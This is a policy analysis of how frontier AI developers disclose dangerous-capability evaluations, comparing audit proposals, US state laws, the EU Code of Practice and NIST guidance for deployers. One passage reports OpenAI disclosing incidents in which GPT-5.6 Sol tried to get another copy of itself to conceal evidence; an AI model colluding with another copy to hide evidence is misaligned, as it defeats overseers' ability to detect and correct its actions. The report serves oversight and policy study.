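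The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | Recommended now for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
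| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checking | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Labels like these would make attestations easier to interpret. The consultancy with the slide deck would presumably not reach even AAL-1, and readers could see that from the label. They would also learn that no existing audit can rule out deliberate deception by a company.

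Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Audit findings would lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board would see the full version.

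Brundage and colleagues offer some evidence that outside testing helps, citing problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. This evidence supports testing models more directly than it supports auditing whole companies, which would cost more and which nobody has yet done at the higher levels. Some of the paper's many authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from a larger market for audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the auditors would need checking too. The paper recommends an oversight body modelled on the one for auditors of American companies' accounts.

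### When scrutiny punishes openness

Suppose one developer publishes a 200-page system card and another publishes a two-page one. Reviewers find a dozen mistakes in the long card and none in the short one, because it contains hardly any claims that could be wrong. If journalists and customers count mistakes, the second developer looks better, and the first has a reason to publish less next time.

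Reed and colleagues' audit could have had this effect, because they chose three unusually detailed cards and gave no score to companies that had published no card. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the worst at reporting.

Audits can create a similar disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the burden while the public remains exposed to risks from the others. They expect openness to become a commercial advantage if governments and large customers start to prefer audited developers.

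Criticizing developers less because they are open would be a bad solution, since criticism is one of the few things that discourages them from relying on weak evidence. It is better to treat omissions as at least as serious as admitted flaws. STREAM's scoring does this, so the two-page card would score very badly.

OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR was reassured about some of OpenAI's safety practices because the company had detected and shared these incidents. Such credit gives developers a reason to report bad news, but readers should still count the misbehaviour against the model.

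Reviewers can also ask the same question of companies that have disclosed less. For example, a reviewer who criticises Anthropic for the scoring flaws it admitted in its DNA-screening test could ask every other developer that runs such a test how often its scoring makes the same mistakes. The reviewer could then publish the names of those that don't answer.

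## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to publish certain information. The three state laws require public summaries of risk assessments, but none of the three mentions how the developer built its test questions, who the experts were, how they graded the answers, how much statistical power a study had, or how the results compare with earlier ones. The EU's Code of Practice covers most of these details, but in a report to a regulator rather than to the public.

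### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards this total.

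These "frontier developers" must publish a transparency report before or when they make a new or substantially modified model available to others. The duty covers limited releases, including those only to vetted customers, but not early access given to an evaluator such as SecureBio for testing.

Large developers must explain in a published policy how they decide whether a modification to a model is substantial. A model that refuses fewer requests may be more dangerous even if its weights are unchanged. GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer biology questions, so it would not count as a substantial modification under a policy that covered only changes to the weights.

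The required content depends on the company's size. Every frontier developer must report basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only a "large" one, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
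- anything else it did to follow its own risk policy, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework".

A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a frontier model and publish nothing about dangerous-capability tests.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. An uplift study whose control group can use the internet similarly measures what the model adds to public sources.

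A system card can serve as the transparency report. The law doesn't define "summaries", so a large developer could arguably satisfy the duty to report on its evaluations with something like this:

> We used an internal benchmark to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scored below our threshold, so we released it with the safeguards our framework prescribes. One outside firm took part in the testing.

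This passage contains none of the five details, and a 200-page system card goes far beyond it. California's legislators found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistently sufficient and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law they passed sets no standard for reporting a test and only encourages developers to match industry best practice.

### Indirect pressure to report more

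SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could affect how developers report weak studies. A developer that tests 60 people and writes "our trial shows that the model doesn't help novices" might be misleading readers if the confidence interval includes a large increase in success. "We found no significant uplift" would be harder to challenge because it is literally true. The law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest developer with a poor grasp of statistics might escape liability.

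A large developer must also comply with its own framework. If it promises in the framework to publish confidence intervals, California can penalise it for leaving them out. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep them vague.

The framework must describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds, and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When a company rewords a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, this rule would at least let readers learn why, provided the threshold is part of the legal framework and the company accepts that the change is material.

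### Redactions and penalties

Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

SB 53's requirement that developers explain their redactions is stricter than letting them leave gaps without comment, but a developer can largely avoid it by writing less. If its summary never mentions the number of participants in a trial, the developer has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to explain. SB 53 also doesn't require an independent party to check that a redaction was necessary, though voluntary attestation can provide that check.

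Normally every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through the state's public records law. If a model stays inside the company, they may be the only disclosure of its risks that the law requires.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. For the biggest developers, reputation is probably a stronger incentive than the penalties.

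### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

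The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's list of required summaries and its grounds for redaction almost word for word. One difference is that a large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk. The extra detail concerns the developer's general approach, so it needn't cover any particular test.

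Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and contains no test results.

Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The Act does not require these companies to publish reports or entitle them to more information than the public gets.

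### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois adds a requirement for an auditor. Its Governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same summaries as the other two states, but in a machine-readable format. That format would help researchers who collect results automatically, as Reuel and colleagues do, if the summaries are detailed enough to be worth collecting.

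From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. This is much better access than the slide deck gave in the earlier example. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

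The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's transparency requirements and its own framework, not whether the tests were good. If a framework calls for "a benchmark of biological knowledge" and the developer runs the ten-question brewing quiz, an auditor might reasonably find that it complied. An auditor could still catch a developer that skipped a promised test or described its results inaccurately.

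The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers can tell whether the auditor saw raw answers or only averages. State officials are entitled to the redacted version on request. The Act doesn't require developers to give officials the unredacted version, but it exempts any unredacted audit reports officials hold from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

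The three laws compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Trigger | Release of a new or substantially modified model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California |
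| Content on evaluations, from large developers | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside involvement | The same | The same, in machine-readable form |
| Recipients | The public, plus the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public, plus an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | The public, the auditor, and the state emergency agency for internal use |
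| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same, but the auditor sees the originals |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the California and New York laws as signs of an emerging de facto national standard. Developers benefit because they can write one report for several states. But the laws don't specify how developers should report a test, so states that copy the wording leave the same gap.

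### California's laws on auditors

California has taken a different approach to auditing from Illinois. SB 813, which the Governor approved on September 9, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), sets up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to carry out tasks related to selecting and regulating these organizations. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

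Neither law appears to require a developer to publish anything about its evaluations. The California State Senate describes SB 813's framework as voluntary, so an assessment happens only if a developer seeks one. An early draft gave developers an incentive to seek one. If someone sued a developer over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The final summary does not mention this presumption.

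California will therefore have a system for vetting auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois does require this, but gives only general criteria for choosing one. Developers could combine the two approaches by using auditors recognised in California for their Illinois audits. SB 813's working groups could also recommend that assessors check sample sizes, rubrics and experts' qualifications, which would improve the quality of evidence more than either state's current rules do.

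### The EU's report to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model and to assess and reduce its risks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Under Annex XI, they must keep a detailed description of their evaluation methods and results, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

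Signatories must give the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" by the time they put a model on the EU market. For the evaluations relevant to systemic risk, it must include:

- all the results
- the tests and tasks, and how the developer ran and scored them
- how the developer elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, and across model versions and test conditions
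- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

This is far more than the state laws require. Five samples would let readers see whether a test's questions call for facts or plans, which they could not tell about Anthropic's 33 private questions. Because the samples must be random, a developer can't pick its hardest or easiest questions.

Five samples are too few to check the grading, though. If graders made serious mistakes on 10% of the answers, the chance that five random samples include at least one of those answers is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 30 the chance rises to about 96%.

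The Code also requires tests to be reproducible and to have both internal validity, meaning sound methods, and external validity, meaning that the results are informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. It gives large enough samples and measuring statistical power as examples of what internal validity involves. However, its list of contents for the report doesn't specifically include a power calculation or an upper bound on the effect. A developer could therefore meet the standard without reporting statistical power, or report a null result with neither figure, and the AI Office might have to ask for them.

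The Code lets signatories redact this report only where national security laws require it. They can't redact it for commercial reasons, but the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The regulator therefore gets the evidence and hazardous details are kept from attackers, but outside researchers can't check whether the regulator interprets it well.

### The EU's published summary

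Signatories publish a shortened version of the report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. In practice, the public in the EU may have no stronger claim than the public in California to details such as a test's sample size.

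Developers also don't need to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Because this is a relative claim, risk could build up over a series of models, each compared with the last. The Code reduces this danger by normally requiring that the reference model has been through a full risk assessment. But it also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, so the AI Office should check that these increases don't add up.

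### What companies building on the model receive

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers to give documentation to companies that intend to build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. In the earlier example, this would include the software firm that turns the model into a study aid, but probably not the publisher that only sells the finished product.

Annex XII lists the minimum contents. They include:

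- the tasks the model is for, and the acceptable-use policy
- its release date, distribution methods and licence
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- information on the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable.

None of these items covers test results, including those for dangerous capabilities. The last item comes closest, but it covers only where the data came from and how the developer selected it, not how well the model performed. A developer could complete every item for a model that can help novices make a known weapon without mentioning that ability.

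More broadly, the Article also requires the documentation to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to help them meet their own obligations under the Act. The software firm could argue that it can't understand the model's capabilities without knowing that the developer treats the model as High in biology. Under the Code, signatories should normally provide additional information within 14 days if a company needs it for this purpose. But the developer can invoke trade secrets, and the minimum list doesn't support a demand for the underlying evaluations. The firm's best source is usually the public system card.

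### The Commission's enforcement powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the American penalties. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information. However, the fines are for breaching the Act, and a signatory that leaves one item out of its Model Report has not automatically breached it.

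These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret phrases such as "how the evaluations were scored".

### The five disclosures compared

None of the five details is an explicit requirement of any public report under these laws, or of the documentation for companies building on a model. The EU's Model Report is the only one of these documents that must address most of them:

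| Disclosure | What the Model Report must include | What a developer might still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Question construction | A description of the tests and tasks, with random samples | Who wrote the questions and who checked them |
| Expert backgrounds | Comparisons with human baselines, where applicable | The experts' fields, qualifications and working conditions |
| Rubrics | How the developer scored the evaluations | The full rubric and how often graders agreed |
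| Statistical power | No specific item, although the Code's testing standards mention power | The smallest effect the study could have detected |
| Earlier comparisons | Scores across model versions and test conditions | An estimate of how much changes in the test affected the scores |

STREAM calls for public disclosure of nearly everything in the last column, at least for benchmarks. A developer that fully met STREAM would therefore give the public some details that the EU's regulator would have to request. The Model Report's requirement for samples is stronger, because STREAM requires only one sample question and the developer can choose it.

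New York could probably narrow the gap most easily, because it probably wouldn't need a new law. The RAISE Act authorises its new office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could use this power to require large developers to publish sample sizes, confidence intervals and graders' qualifications. The Frontier Model Forum already considers all of these suitable for the public, at least in general terms.

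## How disclosure is meant to protect the supply chain

The law gives companies that build on a model very little information about its dangerous capabilities. A voluntary American draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), goes further. Its chemical and biological appendix suggests that developers disclose all five details that the public reports can omit. The Institute says the purpose is "to promote safety across the AI supply chain", but doesn't explain how a grader's qualifications, for instance, would help a cloud company prevent misuse.

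### What the Institute asks of each company

The Institute argues that misuse risk depends on the model, attackers' motives and resources, how companies build the model into products, and how well society defends itself. Developers know most about the model and control its first release, so most of the guidelines are for them. But in the earlier example, the software firm decides which manuals to connect to its study aid and whom to sell it to.

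The Institute wants developers to publish a transparency report and update it regularly, for example with each major version. Three parts of the report matter most to other companies:

- the methods and results of evaluations, in as much detail as public safety allows
- the safeguards, and how they differ between distribution channels, such as the developer's own API and a cloud company's service
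- the steps that companies building on the model should take to manage misuse.

The appendix suggests that developers also describe how they wrote and checked the questions, who the experts were, which rubric they used, how they calculated an uplift study's sample size and power, and how the results compare with earlier ones. It suggests naming the tools the model could use during the test, too.

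Developers should also share more detailed information with downstream deployers where appropriate, though some threat information may have to stay within trusted networks. The Institute has suggestions for everyone else too:

| Who | What the Institute suggests |
|---|---|
| Companies that supply computing power | Protect model weights against theft |
| Sites that host models for download | Set terms of service against misuse, monitor for it and report it |
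| Companies that adapt a model or build on it | Start from the developer's information, then choose safeguards that suit the product and its users |
| App stores | Do the same as hosting sites, and add safeguards to models that people can use directly |
| Outside evaluators | Provide independent evidence and help set standards |
| Government agencies | Work on sensitive threats in classified settings and enforce the law |
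| Users | Report misuse and flaws |

NIST's draft is a detailed proposal that binds no one, and it is not settled American policy. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft on January 15, 2025, and explained that the Institute had expanded the material on the supply chain after more than 70 experts commented on the first. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of the second comment period on March 15, 2025, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version. The Institute has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

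### The argument in five premises

For disclosure to make deployed products safer in the way the Institute hopes, five things have to be true:

1. The developer's report contains what the deployer needs to know.
2. The deployer can understand it.
3. The model that the developer tested resembles the system that the deployer runs.
4. The information arrives before the deployer decides, and the developer keeps it current.
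5. The deployer has a reason to act on the information and the power to do so.

If each of the five premises held for 80% of deployers, independently of the others, all five would hold for about 33% (0.8⁵). The real figures are unknown, and the premises are probably correlated, since a large cloud company is likely to satisfy most of them and a two-person start-up very few.

A failure in disclosure can also do harm, because a deployer that relies on a result from a different version of the model might drop a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

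### What a deployer needs to know

Reed and colleagues showed in a 2025 audit that published cards have large gaps. But they looked for the information outsiders need to check a test, and deployers mostly need other information.

The software firm needs to know what harmful help the model can give, which safeguards come with the version it rents, and which it should add itself. A card could report all five details in full and still omit this. Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where standing safety instructions apply, is probably more useful to the firm than disclosure of any grader's qualifications.

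The five details help a deployer decide how far to trust a reassuring conclusion. Suppose a developer reports "no significant uplift", and a deployer is thinking of dropping its identity checks. If the developer also reports that each group had 30 people and that the model might have raised the success rate by up to 32 percentage points, a sensible deployer will keep the checks. The details matter less when the developer already treats the model as dangerous, because the deployer should then add protections anyway.

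### Whether the deployer can understand it

Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long, and a publisher of study aids probably doesn't employ a virologist or a statistician to help interpret it. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) warns that long, detailed documents can overwhelm readers. It suggests writing separate versions for different audiences, although this makes the documentation harder to maintain.

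A version for deployers could be very short. For an imaginary model that advises people on growing yeast, it might read:

> We tested this model without its filters. It is about as good as a trained technician at telling a beginner why a yeast culture has failed. The version you are renting has a filter that blocks such questions. The filter works through our API but not on versions you fine-tune. We did not test the model with laboratory equipment or outside documents connected to it. If you connect either, repeat the test in Appendix B before you launch.

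Readers don't need statistics to follow this, but whoever writes a short version can easily leave out a qualification that changes the meaning. "Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2" is much more reassuring than Anthropic's full statement, in which the company admits uncertainty. The developer is also selling the model to the people who will read the short version. That is a good reason to publish the full card as well, so that specialists can compare the two and complain if the short one is misleading.

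### One model, two sets of safeguards

A model's name isn't enough to identify what a developer tested. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters for the public and Mythos has looser ones for vetted users.

Suppose a developer with a similar pair of products sends 100 dangerous questions to the model in three configurations and gets these (invented) results:

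| Configuration | Harmful answers out of 100 | Whose risk the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filters | 2 | Ordinary customers |
| Loose filters | 30 | Vetted customers |
| No filters | 60 | Anyone who steals the weights or gets around the filters |

A company with vetted access would underestimate the number of harmful answers by a factor of 15 if the card reported only that "the model gave harmful answers to 2% of dangerous questions". Reporting only the 60% figure would make the public product look far more dangerous than it is.

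When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, so an evaluator who tests Fable 5.2 with its filters on might be grading some answers from Opus 5. A low score could mean that Fable 5.2 is weak in biology or that Opus 5 wrote some of the answers.

An evaluation result should come with the model version, the filters, any standing instructions, the tools, the distribution channel and the date of the test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider testing a model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product.

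Amironesei and Dunietz's templates handle this badly because they define a model as its architecture and parameters, leaving out components such as the classifiers that filter its answers. Under this definition, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model, so a developer could describe both in one document that never mentions the filters. The templates do let developers add their own fields, so a careful developer could include the filters.

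Amironesei and Dunietz chose this scope because they found too little literature on documenting whole systems, and they invite suggestions for widening the scope. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

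A developer may not be able to test every configuration of a model, since three filter settings, two sets of instructions, three sets of tools and two distribution channels already make 36. It can instead test the extremes. If a model without filters can't perform a dangerous task even with the best available tools, adding filters is unlikely to make it more dangerous. The developer still can't anticipate every tool that customers will connect. The Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the real-world risk, partly because attackers may find new ways to increase a model's capabilities after its release.

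### Timing, corrections and machine-readable reports

The publisher can wait a week before buying, so a report released on launch day is early enough. That may be too late for a cloud company that wants to offer the model the same day, because it has to set its access rules in advance. It needs the main results privately before the launch.

The information can also go out of date. A model's behaviour can change after launch, as SecureBio's tracking showed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all revised something they published. A deployer that saved the original documents would still have the old information.

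The Institute's draft barely covers corrections. It recommends that developers keep a summary of any errors they detect in their disclosures about misuse risk, but lists this summary as "for internal use". Amironesei and Dunietz go somewhat further. They want documents to match the latest version of the model and to show clearly when the developer last updated any information added after release. They add that readers sometimes need to know the reason for an update before they can apply it properly.

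Even so, deployers would have to keep checking the developer's website. A notice in a machine-readable format would let their software do the checking. For the yeast model, such a notice might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 2.1, released May 4 |
| Safeguards and tools during the test | None |
| Test | 40 questions on failed yeast cultures |
| Old result | 28 correct (70%) |
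| Corrected result | 34 correct (85%), 95% interval 74% to 96% |
| Reason | The autograder rejected six correct answers that gave temperatures in Fahrenheit |
| Developer's threshold | 80% |
| Conclusion | Changed from "below threshold" to "above threshold" |

The deployer could set its software to alert someone only when the conclusion or the safeguards change. This would deal with the objection that companies will ignore notices if they get one for every corrected typo.

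Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations publish both machine-readable and human-readable documentation. Their template for models has eight main fields, including evaluation and maintenance, but only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. A developer could therefore follow the template in full without reporting any test or explaining how it communicates changes.

The draft lets anyone fix this by writing a "profile", which adapts the template to a particular use or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field mandatory and split it into smaller ones. A profile for models with dangerous capabilities could require the evaluation field and add entries for the five details and the configuration tested. NIST says the next revision of the draft may be the final one. It then plans to submit the document to the committee that represents the United States in international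 AI standards work.

NIST is also planning guidance on AI incidents. According to MeriTalk, participants at a workshop of more than 400 people stressed that responders need useful evidence and clear responsibilities across vendors. The guidance could help deployers learn about misuse elsewhere, but it may not cover corrected test scores, because they aren't incidents.

### Reason and power to act

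A deployer that understands the risk may still do nothing about it. If the software firm checks every customer's identity, some customers may go to a competitor that doesn't. The firm pays the whole cost of the checks, but they mostly protect strangers who might otherwise be attacked. The firm may also have little control over the model, since a company that rents a closed model can't retrain it.

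For many risks, it is better for developers to handle safety themselves, because a filter on the developer's servers protects every product that uses those servers, whereas a warning protects only the products whose makers act on it. But the filter doesn't protect people from an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer. The developer may also be unable to tell whether a question that arrives through the software firm's account comes from a university laboratory or an anonymous teenager, which the firm can find out.

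Developers can also give deployers a reason to act by writing protections into the contract. A clause that requires identity checks would apply to the firm and to any competitor that uses the same model. Disclosure would still help the firm understand why the clause exists and design its checks accordingly, but the contract would probably do more to make the firm act.

### A cloud company that hosts a closed model

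The cloud company can't change the model, but it can decide whether to offer it, which customers to admit, and how closely to watch for misuse.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones could change a hosting company's decision on access. If the new model has crossed a threshold that none of the company's hosted models had reached, the access rules for those models are probably too loose for the new one. Statistical power matters if the company is relying on a null result. For example, it might plan to let anonymous users try the model because an uplift study found no significant effect, then reconsider when it sees that the data don't rule out a large one.

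The questions, the experts' backgrounds and the rubric are unlikely to change anything. They might show that the test was worthless, but the company would then have to rely on other evidence about the model, such as an outside evaluator's report.

Even more importantly, the company needs to know which of the developer's filters work on its service and who monitors the traffic, because if each side assumes that the other is monitoring it, nobody does. The Institute suggests that developers ask their distribution channels to monitor for misuse and to share how they do it.

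### A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model

Suppose a company that sells software to breweries downloads an open-weight model and trains it on fermentation records. The developer's filters ran on the developer's own servers, so the company doesn't have them. The extra training may also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests and better at giving laboratory advice. The developer's safety results for its filtered service therefore no longer apply to the company's model.

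The company therefore has to test its own version, and most of the five details would help. It needs to know how the developer built the questions to reuse them or write similar ones. It needs the rubric to grade the original and fine-tuned models the same way. The experts' backgrounds would matter only when it hires graders.

Information on statistical power would show whether the test is large enough. On a 33-question test where both models score around 50%, a difference of less than about 24 points could be due to chance, assuming the two scores are independent. Comparing the models question by question could detect smaller differences, but the company would probably still want a longer test.

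The developer's comparisons with earlier models could save the company a great deal of money. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly recommends that organisations with limited resources compare a model with a widely used one whose risks are better understood. In its example, a laboratory study has found that model A gives people enough help to make a virus. If model B does significantly worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable.

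A model can be much less dangerous than A and still be dangerous, so this example is weaker than it looks. The brewery company would do better to compare its model with one that gave people little help. The models in Active Site's 2025 trial are possible candidates, since the trial makes it unlikely that they more than roughly tripled novices' success. If the fine-tuned model scored no higher than those models on the same test, in the same format and without safeguards, the company would have some reason to think that its model helps novices no more than they did.

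The shortcut works only if the company has the test questions. If the developer used a private test, the company can't repeat it, however complete the description, and will have to use a public benchmark or hire an evaluator such as SecureBio.

The company also has more responsibility than the cloud company, because the developer can do little after release. The Institute points out that the options for withdrawing a model are severely limited once its weights are widely available. If the developer later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can only notify the people who downloaded it and hope they act.

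### A firm that connects an agent to laboratory tools

Suppose a developer tests a model by asking it questions, and a firm then connects the model to a robot that moves liquids between test tubes, software for analysing DNA, and a supplier's ordering system.

Knowing how the developer built the questions could change the firm's decision, because it would show that the test didn't cover this kind of product. A comparison of the model with and without tools would also be useful. The Institute cites pilot studies by the American and British AI safety institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use bioinformatics software. A comparison with last year's model would be useful only if both models had tools.

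Knowing the statistical power of an uplift study wouldn't help the firm much. A robot might do the steps that most novices failed in Active Site's trial, so the trial's upper limit on uplift doesn't apply to the firm's product, and a larger trial of people working by hand wouldn't change that. Knowing the experts' backgrounds or the rubric for written answers wouldn't help much either.

The firm needs its own test with harmless materials. It could ask its agent to produce a pure culture of baker's yeast, then check the plates. Less guidance exists for such tests than for benchmarks. The July 2026 practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science do not cover evaluations of agents, because these raise extra questions about the agent's reliability, the software around it and the isolated environment it runs in. The Network says many of its practices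 still apply and refers readers to other guidance.

The Institute classes laboratory automation as a capability with important legitimate uses but serious potential for harm. For such capabilities, it suggests verifying that users belong to an institution, monitoring them more closely, and working with DNA suppliers on screening orders. The firm could adopt all of these measures without reading any test results.

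The table summarises which details could change a decision in each case:

| Disclosure | Cloud company | Company fine-tuning open weights | Firm adding laboratory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question construction | Rarely | Yes, for repeating the test | Yes, if the test involved no tools |
| Expert backgrounds | No | Only for hiring graders | No |
| Rubric | No | Yes, for grading both versions alike | No |
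| Statistical power | Yes, if it relies on a null result | Yes, for planning its own test | No |
| Earlier comparisons | Yes, if the model crosses a new threshold | Yes, for choosing a reference model | Only with and without tools |

In all three cases, the configuration tested matters at least as much as any of the five details. The details help these companies mainly by making it easier for specialists to catch a bad test before anyone relies on its conclusion.

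### Auditors, insurers and procurement teams

Most deployers will probably never check a rubric, but someone could do it for them. If 500 companies each spend 20 hours reviewing the same system card, they spend 10,000 hours in total. One competent reviewer could instead spend 200 hours on it and publish the findings for everyone. The reviewer wouldn't know how each company has set up its product, so each company would still have to check its own setup.

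Auditors are well placed to do this, especially if they can see unredacted material. But the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, so a clean audit does not give a deployer evidence that a test was good.

Insurers have a financial reason to look more closely. Suppose an insurer believes the software firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to $100 million of insured damage, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If identity checks halve the risk, the insurer can afford to take up to $5,000 off the premium, which might pay for the checks. However, no insurer has enough experience of AI-assisted attacks to know the chance is 1 in 10,000. If it could be ten times higher or lower, the maximum discount could be anywhere from $500 to $50,000. Better evaluations would narrow this range only a little, because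 they don't measure how many people will attempt an attack.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) claims that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, regulatory compliance and third-party credentialing. The comment comes from a small organisation and its summary gives no figures, so it is weak evidence that insurers already use evaluation results.

Procurement teams may have the most influence, because they can refuse to buy. A large customer could ask every supplier which configuration the developer tested, how large an effect the study could have missed, and how the supplier will pass on corrections. A supplier that can't answer would have to ask the developer. But a busy team might reduce the answers to a single score and buy the model with the highest one. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM this way.

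### Do deployers use system cards?

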